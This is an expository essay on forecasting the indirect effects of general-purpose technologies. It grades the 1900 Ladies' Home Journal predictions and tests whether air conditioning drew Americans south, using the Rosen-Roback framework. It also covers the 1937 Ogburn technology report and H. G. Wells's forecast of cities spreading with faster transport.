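# Forecasting how general-purpose technologies change where people live and what gets built

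## What counts as an indirect effect, and as having foreseen it?

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and the internet are the usual examples. People adopt such a technology for what it does for them directly. Once millions have adopted it, it also changes things that nobody adopted it to change, such as which regions grow, how far people live from their work, where factories stand, and what governments and utilities have to build. Inventors, planners, novelists and salesmen have forecast such changes for well over a century, with very uneven results.

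In December 1900 the Ladies' Home Journal (1900) ran a page of forecasts for 2001 that still circulates, with twenty-eight headings ranging from suburbs to seedless melons. The writer, John Elfreth Watkins Jr., said he had asked the "wisest and most careful men" in American science and learning what would happen in their own fields over the coming century, and had transcribed their answers. He named none of them. Under one heading city houses have practically vanished, but two headings later central plants are sending cool air to them. This contradiction probably arose because each expert kept to his own subject, and apparently nobody had the job of working out how one change would affect another.

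### How four of the forecasts turned out

Watkins predicted that Americans in 2001 would live in the suburbs, a few minutes and a penny fare from the office. He was right about the direction. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Demographic Trends in the 20th Century* reports that half of the population lived in suburbs by 2000, defined as the parts of metropolitan areas outside their central cities. According to PBS, the suburban share doubled between 1900 and 1950 and doubled again by 2000, which implies that it started at about an eighth. But Watkins expected almost no one to live in central cities, and about three in ten Americans still did in 2000, since four in five lived in metropolitan areas.

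Watkins also wrote that people would turn on hot or cold air "from spigots". He was right that houses would be cooled, but he expected the air to come from a plant serving a whole city, as gas came from a gasworks. Instead, households got their own machines. The Energy Information Administration's *Appliances in U.S. Households, Selected Years, 1980-2001* reports that in 2001, 55% of homes had central air conditioning, meaning one system for a whole house, and another 23% had room units. Watkins made the same mistake about cooking. He expected electric dish-washers and coffee-grinders to be in huge commercial kitchens that sent out finished meals, but by 2001 just over half of households had a dishwasher at home.

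Whether the forecast "Automobiles will be Cheaper than Horses are to-day" came true depends on which horse the scorer picks. The Saturday Evening Post (2011), the Journal's old sister magazine, priced a work horse of 1900 at $225 to $250, or about $6,400 after adjusting for inflation. It found that this would buy a bottom-of-the-range import and called the forecast "just barely true". But the 1900 census, reprinted in Roberts's *The Horse*, valued the average farm horse aged two or more at $53, and even in Rhode Island the average was only about $87. By the Post's inflation adjustment, $53 comes to roughly $1,400, and nobody was selling new cars for that. The Post may have had heavy city draught horses in mind.

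The best prediction on the page appears under the heading "Oranges will Grow In Philadelphia". Watkins wrote that fast refrigerated transport would let farmers in South America, South Africa, Australia and the South Sea Islands, where the seasons are opposite to North America's, supply Americans with fresh summer produce in winter. *Increased U.S. Imports of Fresh Fruit and Vegetables* (Huang and Huang, 2007) reports that Southern Hemisphere countries supplied 32% of the value of American fresh fruit imports in 2004–06. Chile alone supplied 71% of the imported grapes, and most imported grapes arrive in winter. It was a good forecast, but less of a leap than it looks, because Watkins's expert only had to imagine an existing trade growing and adding a new customer. *Technology in Australia 1788-1988* (Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering) dates Australia's first refrigerated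 apple shipment to 1888, when the country was already exporting apples to England.

### Inventions, adoption, direct effects and indirect effects

The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg gave the standard account of general-purpose technologies in 1995. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, quote the core of it: "potential for pervasive use in a wide range of sectors" and "technological dynamism". Jovanovic and Rousseau turn this into a test of whether a technology spreads to most sectors and gets better and cheaper over time. General-purpose technologies differ from merely useful ones because their improvements and their uses reinforce each other. A better motor makes it worthwhile for factory owners to invent new uses for motors, those inventions enlarge the market for motors, and the larger market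 pays for better ones.

Economists call the inventions on the users' side complementary inventions. They can be machines, laws or ways of organising work, and without them a technology may do very little. Agrawal and colleagues cite research on American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. Hospitals with plenty of health-IT workers nearby cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without them still had substantially higher costs and little benefit after six years. A forecaster could not have predicted this difference from knowledge of the software alone.

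Air conditioning and refrigeration fit the definition poorly. The National Science Board's *General Purpose Technologies* (2018) lists electricity, steam, semiconductors and the internet among its examples, but not air conditioning or refrigeration. Agrawal and colleagues mention the internal combustion engine, which brings cars into scope. In homes, cooling is better seen as one of the complementary inventions through which electricity changed daily life. It is still a useful case, because much of a general-purpose technology's effect on where people live and what gets built comes through such inventions.

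A forecast about any of these technologies can concern four different things, and Watkins's article has specimens of each:

- **The invention.** Something will exist and work. He forecast military air-ships three years before the Wright brothers flew.
- **Adoption.** People will take it up. He expected automobiles to replace "every horse vehicle now known". He also expected air-ships never to compete with ships and surface vehicles for passengers, so he had the invention roughly right and its adoption badly wrong.
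- **The direct effect.** It will do something for its user. A one-pound motor, he wrote, would do the work of a pair of horses.
- **The indirect effect.** Something further will change because so many people use it. He wrote that the disappearance of the horse and its stable would "reduce the house-fly".

The decline in flies as cars replaced horses is clearly an indirect effect, since no one buys a car to get rid of flies, and one car in a town of horses would not do it. Other cases are less clear. A clerk who buys a car and moves five miles out gets a faster trip, which is a direct effect. When half the town does the same, the shops follow and the tram loses its passengers, which are indirect effects.

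### One chain, link by link

Air conditioning has one of the longest chains of effects. The direct effect is a cooled room. Next, households cool the whole house. In the South Atlantic states, from Delaware to Florida, the share of homes with central air conditioning rose from 37% in 1980 to 81% in 2001, according to U.S. Energy Information Administration surveys. By 2020, 93% of Southern households used some form of air conditioning, according to the agency's *Nearly 90% of U.S. households used air conditioning in 2020* (2022).

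Migration comes next, and is the first indirect effect. If hot summers no longer put people off, more of them will take a job in Houston or retire to Florida. The population did move that way. According to the Census Bureau, the share of Americans living in the South and West rose from 38% in 1900 to 58% in 2000. Over the same period, Florida rose from 33rd to 4th among the states in population, and Arizona from 48th to 20th.

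The newcomers need power stations, power lines and water. ACHR News' *South Leads Growth in Use of Electricity for AC* (2013), a trade-press report on federal data, said air conditioning used 21% of household electricity in the South, and that the amount had grown 43% since 1993. Nationally, home cooling used about 254 billion kilowatt-hours in 2020, up from 186 billion in 2009, according to ACHR News' *Home AC Use Climbs Along With Temperatures*. Migration accounts for only part of that growth, since the 2013 report also cites heavier use of air conditioning and larger homes. An air conditioner can run in the desert wherever the grid reaches, but a growing desert city also has to bring in water. Finally, the United States divides House seats among the states by population after each census, and electoral votes follow the seats, so a state that grows faster than the rest gains weight in Congress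 and in choosing the president.

Watkins's experts got as far as the cooled house. Their Americans move to the suburbs, but nobody in the article moves to Arizona.

One reason forecasters so often stop early is that a chain of claims becomes less likely with each step. The chain here has five claims: cooled rooms, cooled houses, migration, new infrastructure and shifted political weight. If a forecaster gives each one an 80% chance, provided the one before it comes true, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or about 33%, and a careful person might reasonably decline to publish a forecast with those odds.

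The same arithmetic misleads in the other direction, because the last claim can come true for reasons outside the chain. The Census Bureau reports that the West grew faster than every other region in each decade of the twentieth century. In the early decades, hardly any home had mechanical cooling. Someone who predicted in 1900 that political weight would shift west would have been right without considering air conditioning.

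### A grading scale

To have foreseen an indirect effect, someone must have stated it publicly before it happened. How much credit the forecast then deserves depends on five particulars:

- **Mechanism:** why the technology would lead to the effect.
- **Direction:** more or less, toward or away. On its own this is worth little, since a coin gets it right half the time.
- **Size:** how large the change would be, from a correct starting point.
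- **Place:** where it would happen, and where it would not.
- **Date:** by when.

The forecasts about suburbs, cooled air, cars and fruit all have the same target date, the start of 2001, so the date doesn't distinguish them. A century is also a long time to allow for a forecast to come true. The evidence from the other four particulars is mixed.

| Forecast for 2001 | Mechanism | Direction | Size | Place |
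|---|---|---|---|---|
| People live in suburbs | Quick, cheap trips to work | Right | Too large: half of Americans, not nearly all | None given |
| Houses have cooled air | City plants pipe it in; wrong | Right | None given | City houses |
| Cars cost less than horses did in 1900 | None given | Depends on the horse | The price of a horse, never stated | None given |
| Summer fruit arrives in winter | Refrigerated transport and opposite seasons; right | Right | None given | Right, above all for South America |

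The clause about a correct starting point comes from another of Watkins's predictions, that suburban living would let Americans live fifty years "instead of thirty-five as at present". The Post gives life expectancy as 47.8 years in 1900 and 77 in 2000. Watkins was right that it would rise, but his starting figure was more than twelve years too low and he forecast only about half the actual gain.

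A forecast that satisfies all five particulars is a hit only if the technology also caused the change. The test is what would have happened without the technology (the counterfactual). The fruit forecast shows why this matters. Refrigerated ships were already carrying apples in 1888, yet American imports of fresh fruit and vegetables grew from $2.7 billion a year in 1990–92 to $7.9 billion in 2004–06. Huang and Huang attribute the growth to rising incomes, trade agreements and better technology. Refrigeration made the trade possible, but other factors seem to have determined when it became large. A forecaster who reasoned from refrigeration alone would have predicted the right outcome without knowing whether to expect it in 1910 or 1990.

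Dropping the causal requirement would also reward people for extending a trend. This is often a very good way to forecast, but correctly extending the West's growth is no evidence that the forecaster understood what air conditioning would do. Someone can also understand a mechanism perfectly and still forecast wrongly because a war or a law had the opposite effect.

### Hindsight and selection

Watkins's page is famous because some of it came true. The linguistics blog Language Log noted that people had discussed it widely on the web, and judged it more successful than most of what science fiction has projected. That judgment is fair, but the page's success also makes it unrepresentative of old forecasts. As the Post observed, readers promptly forget most new-year forecasts, while the correct ones come to seem inevitable and obvious. Selection determines which old forecasts people still read,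 and hindsight makes the outcomes look more predictable than they were.

Selection alone can make lucky guesses look like foresight. If a thousand writers each publish a bold guess with a 1% chance of coming true, about ten will be right by luck, and those are the ones a later magazine reprints. Spectacular failures are also remembered, sometimes on weak evidence. Thomas Watson of IBM is supposed to have put world demand for computers at five machines, but Agrawal and colleagues are careful to write that he "allegedly" said so. Vague and half-right forecasts, which are probably the majority, don't get retold.

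The Post scored Watkins's predictions sympathetically, but it still simplified what he had written. Among the misses, it quoted his claim that the horse would be practically extinct and omitted his next sentence, which said a few would be kept for racing, hunting and exercise. It also quoted his forecast of hot meals arriving by pneumatic tube but cut the words "or automobile wagons", which describe ordinary food delivery fairly well. It concluded that all his predictions were improvements in American life, although he had forecast guns whose shells would destroy whole cities.

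The remedy is to fix the list of forecasts before looking at the outcomes and then score them all, as researchers have since done with large collections of forecasts. This is rarely possible for a single historical case. A historian starts from a known result, such as the growth of Phoenix or the spread of the suburbs, and works back to whoever predicted it. This finds people like the novelist H. G. Wells, who wrote about spreading cities in 1901, but misses contemporaries who argued equally well for the opposite. Finding nobody is also weak evidence that nobody foresaw the result, since the forecast may be in a trade journal no one has digitised. A historian can still look for contrary forecasts from the same years and count those as well.

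## Did air conditioning move Americans south, and who expected it?

Economists have mostly not found the changes in wages and house prices that they would expect if air conditioning had drawn Americans south. In the popular account, Americans moved south once air conditioning made the summers bearable. The historian Raymond Arsenault made a scholarly case for this account, arguing that the air conditioner changed the region's society and economy, and so helped bring about the "Americanization of Dixie". The account is easy to believe because home cooling and the South's population both grew rapidly after the Second World War.

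### When cooling spread, and when the South grew

Engineers began cooling factories at the start of the twentieth century to make them more productive. Cooling took another seven decades to become routine in homes and offices, according to Martorelli (2026). The Edison Electric Institute estimated in 1940 that about 90% of the country's air-conditioning capacity was in shops and other businesses that used it to keep people comfortable. At the end of 1941, none of the dozen companies selling those systems had a practical unit for the typical house, according to Financial History (2026), which published Martorelli's article. The War Production Board then restricted production and asked stores to lend their equipment to war plants.

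The home market for air conditioning opened after the war. Manufacturers sold 400,000 room coolers in 1951 and ran out of stock, according to The Saturday Evening Post's *How the 1950 Home Looked in 1900*. Central air came later, and most homes in the South Atlantic states still lacked it in 1980.

Glaeser and Tobio (2007), in *The Rise of the Sunbelt*, define the South as the eleven states of the old Confederacy. The South's share of the American population rose from 24% in 1950 to 30% in the mid-2000s. The average southern county had 76% of the national average income in 1950 and 94% in 2000.

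The timing only loosely fits the popular account. Across the study's 135 metropolitan areas, a January 10°F warmer was associated with about 8% more population growth in the 1950s, and January temperature alone explained more than a fifth of the variation in growth. Few homes had air conditioning then, and few people need it in January. July heat, which air conditioning does relieve, was a much weaker predictor. It had no relation to growth in the 1960s, and the link is statistically clear only from the 1980s, when a July 10°F hotter was associated with about 4% more growth.

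A defender of the popular account can fairly reply that central air was spreading through southern homes in the 1980s. Population figures can't show whether air conditioning caused the growth, because a region also grows when its employers pay better or its builders put up cheap houses.

### What wages and house prices reveal

Glaeser and Tobio used a framework named after the economists Sherwin Rosen and Jennifer Roback to tell these causes apart. It assumes spatial equilibrium, meaning that people keep moving until nobody can gain by moving again. If wages are higher in one city than in another and living costs are the same, the higher-wage city must be a worse place to live, or more people would move there. Wages and house prices therefore reflect how much people like a place, and each possible cause of growth affects them differently.

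| What improved | Population | Incomes | House prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity | Up | Up | Up |
| Pleasantness | Up | Down | Up |
| Housing supply | Up | Down | Down |

When firms become more productive, they raise pay to attract workers, and the newcomers push up house prices. When a place becomes more pleasant, people move there even without better pay, and their competition for jobs and houses lowers incomes and raises house prices. When builders can add houses more easily, house prices fall, and people accept slightly lower pay because living there costs less. The popular account is that air conditioning made the South more pleasant, which predicts lower incomes and higher house prices there.

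The framework also gives sizes. Let N, W and P be the South's extra growth in population, incomes and house prices over a decade, compared with the rest of the country. Then:

- Productivity change = (1 − β − γ)N + (1 − γ)W
- Pleasantness change = αP − W
- Housing supply change = N + W − [δ/(δ − 1)]P

Here α is the share of spending that goes on housing, which Glaeser and Tobio set at 0.3. Labour's share of production costs, β, is 0.6, and γ is the share of capital that can move between regions. The parameter δ measures how fast building costs rise as buildings get taller. Glaeser and Tobio tried both 1.5 and 3 for δ, since nobody knows its value precisely.

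The second equation, a household budget, matters most for air conditioning. If housing takes 30% of spending, a 10% rise in house prices costs residents about 3% of their income. If incomes also rose by 3%, residents are as well off as before, and there is no reason to think the place became more or less attractive. (Glaeser and Tobio write that incomes outpace house prices when productivity rises, but their equations imply the reverse, with house prices rising about 3.3% for each 1% rise in incomes.) If residents' purchasing power rises while the population stays in equilibrium, something else about the place must have become less attractive by the same amount.

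### The 1980s worked through

In the 1980s, the population of southern metropolitan areas grew about 5.9% more than that of other metropolitan areas, while incomes grew 0.1% less and house prices 17.2% less. The price figures come from repeat sales of the same houses, so they don't count the higher quality of new houses as a price increase.

Pleasantness changed by 0.3 × (−17.2) − (−0.1), or about −5.1%. Cheaper housing left southerners about 5% better off, but too few people moved in to eliminate that gain, so the model implies that the South became about 5% less attractive in other ways, relative to the rest of the country. Housing supply rose by 5.9 − 0.1 + 3 × 17.2, or about 57%, if δ is 1.5, and by about 32% if δ is 3. Productivity barely changed. The published estimate is 1.1%, which requires γ to be 0.2. With the 0.3 that Glaeser and Tobio state, the estimate is 0.5%.

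If air conditioning had instead made the South 5% more attractive and nothing else had changed, the same equations, with γ at 0.2 and δ at 1.5, would give about 15% more people, incomes about 4% lower and house prices about 4% higher. In fact, the South's relative incomes stayed flat and its relative house prices fell sharply.

The same calculation for each decade gives these estimates for the South compared with the rest of the country, in approximate percentages. Glaeser and Tobio measured the first three columns of figures, and the last three are inferred from the model.

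| Decade | Population | Incomes | House prices | Productivity | Pleasantness | Housing supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | −1.7 | −5 to 1 |
| 1960s | 1.7 | 7.8 | 0.6 | 6.6 | −7.6 | 8 to 9 |
| 1970s | 8.6 | 6.4 | −3.5 | 6.8 | −7.4 | 20 to 25 |
| 1980s | 5.9 | −0.1 | −17.2 | 1.1 | −5.0 | 32 to 57 |
| 1990s | 6.5 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 2.7 | −1.6 | 7 |

A 1% gain in productivity adds between 5.7 and 12.8 times as many people as a 1% gain in housing supply, depending on δ. With that difference taken into account, productivity explains nearly all the growth of the 1950s and 1960s, and housing supply explains nearly all of it in the 1980s. The two contributed about equally in the 1970s and 1990s. Pleasantness fell in every decade, which Glaeser and Tobio called probably the biggest surprise in their results.

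They also repeated the analysis with individual census records, so that an influx of better-educated workers would not be counted as higher productivity. This lowered the estimated 1970s productivity gain from 6.8% to 5.0%, and pleasantness still fell.

The estimated value of warm winters did somewhat better than that of the South as a whole, rising in the 1960s and 1970s, when California's house prices were climbing. The value of hot summers fell throughout. In 1990 people needed about 4% more in real wages to live with a July ten degrees hotter, and by 2000 they seem to have needed another 6%, though that estimate is imprecise. This doesn't fit the popular account well, because air conditioning should have made hot summers matter less.

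Why southern builders built so much is still unclear. Between 2000 and 2005, southern counties issued about 20% more building permits per unit of land than other counties. Glaeser and Tobio tried to explain the gap with incomes, house prices, existing density and the number of local governments, but controlling for these made the gap larger.

### Does this rule air conditioning out?

The South might have grown less without air conditioning even if, as Glaeser and Tobio argue, the sun did not drive its growth. They did not measure the effect of air conditioning. They measured whether the South became more attractive relative to other places, which depends on many things besides cooling. As Americans grew richer, they probably became willing to pay more to avoid hot summers. If so, air conditioning could have raised the South's appeal while rising incomes lowered it. Glaeser and Tobio accept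 this, and suspect that the South's appeal would have fallen further without cooling.

Their method also measures the tastes only of people who are nearly indifferent about where to live, because prices reflect those people's preferences. It misses the tastes of a retired couple who would have moved to Florida at almost any price. The model assumes that people and prices adjust fully within each decade and that moving costs nothing.

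In a 2012 study covering 1960 to 1990, the economist Jeff Biddle tested more directly whether air conditioning drew households to hot places. He looked at elderly people, since most retirees don't depend on local jobs, and found little evidence that as air conditioning spread, more of them moved to the climates where it would make the biggest difference. He then compared wages and rents across metropolitan areas. If cooling had made hot places nicer, people should have accepted lower pay or higher rents to live there. The implicit price of a hot-summer climate did not change significantly from 1960 to 1980, and by 1990 it was significantly negative, meaning residents were compensated for the heat through higher pay or lower rents.

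Biddle's result is harder to explain away than Glaeser and Tobio's because he looked specifically at the climates where cooling should matter. But it has the same weakness, because if people minded heat more as their incomes rose, that could have hidden a real benefit from cooling.

That benefit certainly included a large fall in deaths from heat. Barreca, Clay and colleagues (2016), in *Adapting to Climate Change*, matched monthly death counts for each state from 1900 to 2004 with daily temperatures, and compared unusually hot months with ordinary ones in the same state and season. Over the century, the effect on mortality of a day averaging above 80°F fell by about 75%, almost all of it after 1960. That amounts to about 20,000 fewer deaths a year. The spread of home air conditioning accounts for essentially the whole decline, which has no statistical relation to electrification or the number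 of doctors per head.

No experiment assigned air conditioners to states at random, so Barreca and colleagues looked for patterns that another cause would be unlikely to produce. Home cooling made no difference to deaths on days below 80°F. It protected people over 65 more than others, and it cut deaths from heart and lung disease but not from car accidents. This is good evidence that air conditioning directly reduced deaths.

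The fact that air conditioning saved lives in Houston doesn't show that it persuaded people to move there. Barreca and colleagues also estimated that, at 1980 levels of adoption, home cooling gave households a gain of $112 to $225 per household a year beyond what they paid for it, in 2012 dollars. Even the higher figure is under half a percent of a typical household's income at the time.

The two papers together allow a rough estimate of the migration. In the Rosen-Roback equations, with the same parameters as before, each 1% gain in a region's pleasantness adds about 3% to its population. If cooling was worth 1% of income more to a southern household than to a northern one, which is a generous assumption given the national average, southern metropolitan areas would have gained about 3% in population from it. They outgrew the others by about 27% over the five decades, so on these numbers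 home air conditioning caused roughly a ninth of the difference. The estimate could easily be out by a factor of two or three, especially if households gave little thought to the lower risk of death when deciding what cooling was worth to them. Home cooling would be the main cause only if the error were much larger than that.

### Cooling at work

Air conditioning might instead have drawn people south by making employers there more productive. Factories were the first to buy it. In 1942 the War Production Board moved equipment out of shops and into war plants, and in January 1945 *Should factories be air-conditioned?* (HPAC Engineering, 1945) examined its effect on workers' output. If cooling let a mill in Georgia run as well in August as one in Massachusetts, southern wages would rise and people would follow the jobs. This is the pattern in the data before 1980.

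The timing is at least compatible with an effect of air conditioning. From 1950 to 1980, places with Julys ten degrees hotter had about 2% faster income growth per decade, and after 1980 the link disappeared. That is roughly what one would expect if cooled workplaces had closed a gap between hotter and cooler places by then.

But other changes were also affecting southern employers in those years. Glaeser and Tobio list the move out of farming, falling transport costs, the end of Jim Crow, right-to-work laws and state subsidies for industry, and they don't try to separate their effects. Cooling is another possible explanation. A convincing test would compare otherwise similar plants, or industries that suffer more and less from heat, before and after cooling arrived. Without such a test, the productivity explanation is plausible but unproven. It also differs from the popular one, because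 the migrants are following pay and may not like the climate.

### Congress and the presidency

Air conditioning explains little of the South's gain in political power, though many people credit it. The South's share of the national population rose from 24% to 30%, which amounts to about 26 of the 435 House seats. If home cooling added 3% to the South's population, it moved about three seats and the same number of electoral votes. That would matter in a presidential election as close as that of 2000, which George W. Bush won by 271 to 266, but in very few others.

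Political change may also have helped bring people south. Southern metropolitan areas pulled clearly ahead in population only after 1970, which Glaeser and Tobio take as support for the idea that the civil rights era was a turning point. Some of the research they cite attributes the South's economic success to new political competition after Jim Crow and to leaders who courted industry instead of defending white supremacy.

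### The 1937 report

In July 1937 the National Resources Committee, a federal planning body, published *Technological trends and national policy, including the social implications of new inventions*, the most serious early attempt to forecast the social effects of new technology. William Ogburn, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, directed the work. The report ran to 450,000 words, and according to Time's *Whither Technology?* President Roosevelt took it on a weekend cruise.

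Ogburn wanted to forecast the social effects of existing inventions rather than guess at new ones, and he thought this was feasible because inventions spread slowly. His team studied nineteen useful inventions introduced between 1888 and 1913 and found that, on average, a working model took 24 years to reach its first practical use, another 14 to succeed commercially and 12 more to become important, about fifty years in all. So most of the inventions that would matter in the next generation already existed, and a government could plan for them.

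*Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010) reconstructs Ogburn's method from his papers. Ogburn followed each invention's effects outward, first to producers and consumers, then to how firms and industries organise themselves, and last to families, schools, churches and governments. He compared an invention to a billiard ball that strikes another ball, which strikes another, until the force is spent. He also looked for convergence, and was more confident that an institution would move if several inventions pushed it the same way.

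He acknowledged that many inventions fail, and that cost or a rival product can stop even good ones. He also wrote that it may be easy to identify a tendency but hard to judge its importance, and that an opposing tendency may cancel it. His method therefore produced many predictions about the direction of change but very few about its size.

The committee asked for a permanent board to watch thirteen inventions. Science News' *From the July 31, 1937, issue* (1937) lists the mechanical cotton picker first and air conditioning second. The list also includes television, plastics, synthetic rubber, the automobile trailer and "tray agriculture".

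### What it forecast about cooling

The committee wrote that lower indoor temperatures from air conditioning "may or may not within the next generation affect southern cities" and encourage factories to grow in warmer regions. *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, a syndicated newspaper story of the time, quoted the report at length, including this passage and another in which the committee said artificial climate might affect where people lived, their health and their work.

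This is a remarkable passage for 1937, when Carrier, the largest company in the business, had just sold a record $15 million worth of air conditioning, according to Fortune's *Can Air Conditioning Cozy Up to American Consumers?* (1938). The committee named the mechanism, the region and the time limit. It also considered factories and migration, while the experts of 1900 had foreseen only cooled houses. People in the trade were thinking about other things. That same year a Carrier vice president, L. R. Boulware, suggested that air conditioning would ease international tension, according to ACHR News' *1930s Bring A/C Into the Mainstream*. In the early 1950s some builders forecast that every $10,000 house would have air conditioning within ten years, as The Saturday Evening Post's *They're Trying to Make Summer Extinct* reported, but their forecast didn't address who would move where.

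The committee's "may or may not" allows for every outcome, so it doesn't predict a direction. The committee identified a question worth watching but declined to answer it. That looks less timid now than it might have in 1990, because after decades of data economists still can't say whether cooling drew factories south, and they have found little sign that it drew households.

Ogburn's fifty-year rule also does fairly badly here. It puts important use in the early 1950s, counting from the first installations. Shops reached that stage sooner, while homes and offices took about seventy years by Martorelli's reckoning.

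### What it forecast about cotton

The committee was much bolder about the cotton picker. It asked whether "the surplus labor of the South" would "flood the northern and western cities". It wrote that the machine might be catastrophic for Black southerners, would change farm tenancy and might greatly alter the South's political system.

People were already publicly worried about the mechanical cotton picker. Time reported that after an inconclusive demonstration of a picker built by the Rust brothers, Secretary of Agriculture Henry Wallace repeated a warning that an efficient machine might displace more than half a million tenant families. He began with the words "If the cotton picker ever comes". Time's *Picker Problems* quotes a Mississippi plantation manager, Archibald Toler, who told reporters "I hope it doesn't work".

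Graded on the same scale as the forecasts of 1900, the two passages come out like this:

| Forecast of 1937 | Mechanism | Direction | Size | Place | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling stimulates factories in warm regions | Lower indoor temperatures | None: "may or may not" | None | Southern cities, warmer regions | Within a generation |
| Cotton picker sends southern labour away | Machine replaces field workers | Right, though put as a question | Millions of workers, in Science News' summary | Northern and western cities; right | None |

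Black and white Southerners did leave in very large numbers, many for the cities the committee had in mind, but it is less clear that the cotton picker caused them to leave. *The Transformation of Southern Agriculture and the Migration of Blacks and Whites* (Fligstein, 2020) sets out the standard economic account, in which machines replaced field labour from 1930 on while industry in the North and West offered better wages. That puts the start of the migration before the committee wrote, and well before manufacturers began selling cotton pickers in quantity after the Second World War. Other farm machinery and northern wages must therefore account for the early migration. Later, migration could also have encouraged mechanization, since planters whose workers had left had good reason to buy pickers.

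The cotton forecast was much better than the one about cooled factories. It was right about the direction and destination of migration, and partly right about the cause. The two forecasts also implied opposite effects on the South's population. If mechanical pickers pushed people out while cooled factories drew them in, the population could have risen or fallen, and a planner would have needed to know which effect was larger and which would come first. Ogburn knew that opposing tendencies could cancel, but he had no way to work out the balance without sizes and dates for each.

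## Did the car spread cities out, and who expected it?

Cars helped spread American cities out, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence that air conditioning moved Americans south. Highways account for about a third of the decline in central cities' population relative to their metropolitan areas between 1950 and 1990. The novelist H. G. Wells forecast the spread half a century before most of those highways opened. Unlike the 1937 committee on cooling, he predicted a direction and published the arithmetic behind his forecast.

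### Wells turns speed into land

Wells (1902), in *Anticipations*, first published in 1901, began by rejecting his own earlier forecast for London. He had assumed that because the city's population had multiplied by seven in a century, it would do so again, and the extra people would have to live in gigantic tenements. He concluded that this forecast was wrong when he asked what had made cities grow.

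His answer was transport. English market towns stood about eight miles apart in farming country because a farmer had to get to market and back in daylight. Railways then made a few cities enormous by bringing in trade from far away, but at first they did nothing for trips within the city, so millions of people crowded within walking distance of the centre. Suburban trains had begun to let people live farther out, which is why the big cities of 1900 were star-shaped, with arms along the railway lines.

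Wells assumed that nobody would regularly spend more than an hour getting to work. A city's greatest radius is then the distance people can travel in an hour, and its greatest area is π times that radius squared.

| How people travel | Speed | Radius | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
| On foot | 4 mph | 4 miles | 50 square miles |
| By horse | 8 mph | 8 miles | 201 square miles |
| By fast suburban transport | 30 mph | 30 miles | 2,827 square miles |
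| As Wells expected by 2000 | Over 100 mph | Over 100 miles | Over 31,400 square miles |

Doubling travel speed quadruples the land people can reach in the same time, because area grows with the square of the radius. Wells called 30 miles an hour "only a very moderate estimate" and expected the better-off commuter of 2000 to have a range of more than 100 miles. He thought a Londoner could then live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, and that all the land from Washington to Albany would be open to people with business in New York or Philadelphia.

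Wells expected people to settle this land unevenly. The countryside, gardens, children's health and the wish for a house of one's own would draw families out of the city, while shops, schools, doctors and the pleasure of crowds would keep them in it. He expected better parcel delivery to weaken the pull of the shops, and he thought schools and doctors would gather people around smaller centres. The old centre would survive as a place for shopping and theatres. Prosperous households would leave first, and tradesmen and repairers would follow them.

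He also described motorways well. He expected motor vehicles to get their own wide asphalt roads, with opposing traffic kept apart and bridges in place of level crossings. But he expected bus companies to build them, and imagined an Englishman reading in 1910 that America and Germany already had thousands of miles of them. In 1950 the United States had only 341 miles of the limited-access roads that later became part of the interstate system.

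### How close he came

*How Long Is the Journey to Work?* (Oyelaran and Whitcombe, 2026) compiles official figures that can be used to check both of Wells's assumptions. In the 2022 federal travel survey, the average American commute covered 13.4 miles in 27.7 minutes, or about 29 miles an hour. (The survey's own average speed is lower, at 25.5 miles an hour, probably because it weights slow short trips and fast long ones equally.) So Wells's "moderate" speed was about right for the car, and his 100 miles an hour was far too fast. His one-hour limit also held up well, since only 9.3% of American commuters spent an hour or more getting to work in 2024.

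The land area was also close to his cautious figure, at least in New York. By the Census Bureau's measure, the continuous built-up area around the city covered about 3,350 square miles in 2000, equal to a circle with a radius of about 33 miles. Greater London, at roughly 600 square miles, would fit in a circle with a radius of 14 miles.

Wells's population forecasts were much worse. He thought London would go "well over twenty millions", but it had about seven million people in 2001. He expected New York, Philadelphia and Chicago each to reach 40 million. The Wilson Quarterly compares that with a New York metropolitan area of 19 million. The comparison is a little harsh, since Wells gave no date for the 40 million and spread them over 31,000 square miles, far more than anyone now counts as metropolitan New York. But his forecast for Philadelphia is too high even with those allowances. Wells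 admitted that he had no data for working out the limits.

The magazine was summarising an article by Paul Crabtree, a retired federal analyst, who scored the dozens of predictions in the book and judged about 80% at least partly right and 60% "extremely accurate". This is better than scoring only the famous ones, but he knew the outcomes when he graded, and "partly right" is a generous category. Scores also depend on the judge's sympathy. For example, The Wilson Quarterly credits Wells with recognising the future of the airplane in a footnote, but in that footnote he accepted that people would fly and thought it unlikely that flying would ever seriously change transport. Watkins had made the same mistake about air-ships in 1900.

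Wells's account of the spreading city still does better than any forecast from 1900 or 1937 on the five points used to grade earlier forecasts. He got the mechanism and direction right, named places and gave a date. He was badly wrong only on size, and even there his modest figure for land was close.

### Do people always travel for an hour a day?

Wells's figure of an hour was a guess. Much later, Yacov Zahavi, who worked at the World Bank, collected travel surveys and concluded that people everywhere spend an average of about an hour a day travelling. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti built a theory on this in *Anthropological Invariants in Travel Behavior* (1994), arguing that an instinct to roam and an instinct to return to a safe "cave" balance at about an hour. If so, faster transport doesn't save people time, because they use it to go farther.

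Marchetti's evidence was mostly about the size of settlements. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour can go 2.5 kilometres out and back in an hour, and a circle of that radius covers about 20 square kilometres. Greek villages have about that much land each, and he reported that no large ancient city had walls more than 5 kilometres across. Berlin also had a radius of 2.5 kilometres in 1800. Its radius grew as horse trams, electric trams, underground trains and cars arrived, and had reached about 20 kilometres by the age of the car.

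Marchetti's hour is the average travel time for a whole day, while Wells's is the limit for a trip in one direction. At the same speed, Marchetti's city therefore has a quarter of the area. At 30 miles an hour, his half-hour trip gives a city of about 700 square miles, close to the size of Greater London, while Wells's full hour gives 2,800, close to the size of New York. Because the method can fit either city depending on which limit is used, it isn't precise enough to predict the size of another.

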